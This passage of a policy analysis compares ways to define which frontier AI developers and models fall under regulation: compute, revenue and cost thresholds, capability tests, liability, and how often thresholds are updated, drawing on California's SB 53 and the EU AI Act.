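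Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations to avoid disputes over what to count. Casper and colleagues mention that legislators may want to regulate developers or families of similar models, but they leave the details to others.

California already has a simpler size test, based on revenue alone. Legislators raised the threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million while SB 53 was in the Assembly, according to the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). A well-funded laboratory with no products to sell would escape the heavier duties even if it trained the world's most capable model. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover such a laboratory.

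#### "Both" or "either"

Anthropic would cover a developer only if it passed both a compute threshold and a financial threshold for its size. Casper and colleagues would cover a model if it passed either a compute threshold or a cost threshold, so that each threshold could catch models the other missed because of error or fraud. For example, a company might not know how much compute went into data it bought, but it has an invoice for the price.

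Requiring a model to exceed both a cost threshold and a compute threshold protects small firms, but a developer can avoid the rules by staying under one of them. Requiring only one is harder to game, but it would cover a start-up that used a lot of cheap compute. A law could combine the two approaches, using a size test to decide which companies have duties, and separate cost and compute thresholds to decide which of their models need the closest testing.

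A size test will miss a small company that builds something dangerous, a risk California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings. Requiring such firms to send the government a short notice would be proportionate, since it would add little burden and officials would learn that the model exists.

Sacks would avoid thresholds altogether. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to a system in which officials approve models. The EU's strict liability rules for products start on 9 December 2026. Liability needs no count of operations and applies to companies of any size. But courts order compensation only after the harm, and no AI company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people. Liability also gives governments no information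 about new models before release, which is the main thing compute thresholds provide.

### Testing capabilities directly

A law could also cover models based on what they can do. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an early version of SB 1047, from May 2024, would have covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This test would have adjusted automatically for better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning. But no known model had passed 10^26 by the end of 2024, so developers would have had nothing to compare their models with. The legislature dropped the test before it passed the bill.

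*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, makes the fullest recent case for a capability test. It argues that the 10^26 threshold never had a strong technical basis, and cites an Epoch AI projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030. It proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with companies, and to update it regularly.

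Anthropic's disclosure makes that projection look too high, but it makes the Center's other concern, that risky models will escape the law, more pressing.

A law that relied on testing trained models could not require a developer to secure its systems or notify the government before training. Test results also depend on how the tester sets up the model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 does much better on some tasks with tools than without them, and that Anthropic's Claude Code product makes the underlying model far more useful for programming. Unless the law specified the tools and the time allowed, a developer could honestly report a low score for a model that users would soon make much more capable.

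Nobody has written a complete set of such tests into law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework because it explains in detail how federal law would override state law, but largely leaves the measurement methods, the threshold definitions and the institutions that would do the testing to others.

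*Beyond FLOPs* is among the sharpest critiques of compute thresholds, yet it also warns that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty for developers. Heim and Koessler would keep compute as the first filter and use capability tests afterwards. They also suggest counting users, to catch models that are widely used without being the most capable. LawAI also recommends pairing a compute filter with capability tests, which seems right. A capability test can also bring models below the compute threshold under the law, as in Europe, where the Commission can designate such models.

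### Keeping the rule up to date

Whatever rule a legislature picks will need regular changes. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds and accounting standards as often as every quarter or half-year. LawAI recommends that the law state its purpose, set dates for review, and assign updates to a body with enough information and expertise.

The EU's arrangement comes closer to this than California's. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold, and add benchmarks and indicators, when algorithms or hardware improve. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission can change the counting rules even more easily, because they are in its own guidelines. It also has some evidence for such changes, because every provider that notifies it submits a compute estimate,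 although it learns less about models below the threshold.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. If it recommends a lower threshold by 1 January 2027 and the legislature enacts it that year, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, a developer could by then reach the same performance with about 40% of the compute it needed when the department reported.

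The department also lacks reported compute totals, so it has to rely on outside estimates and whatever companies choose to disclose. The legislature could require large developers to send the department itemised totals in confidence, including for models below the threshold.
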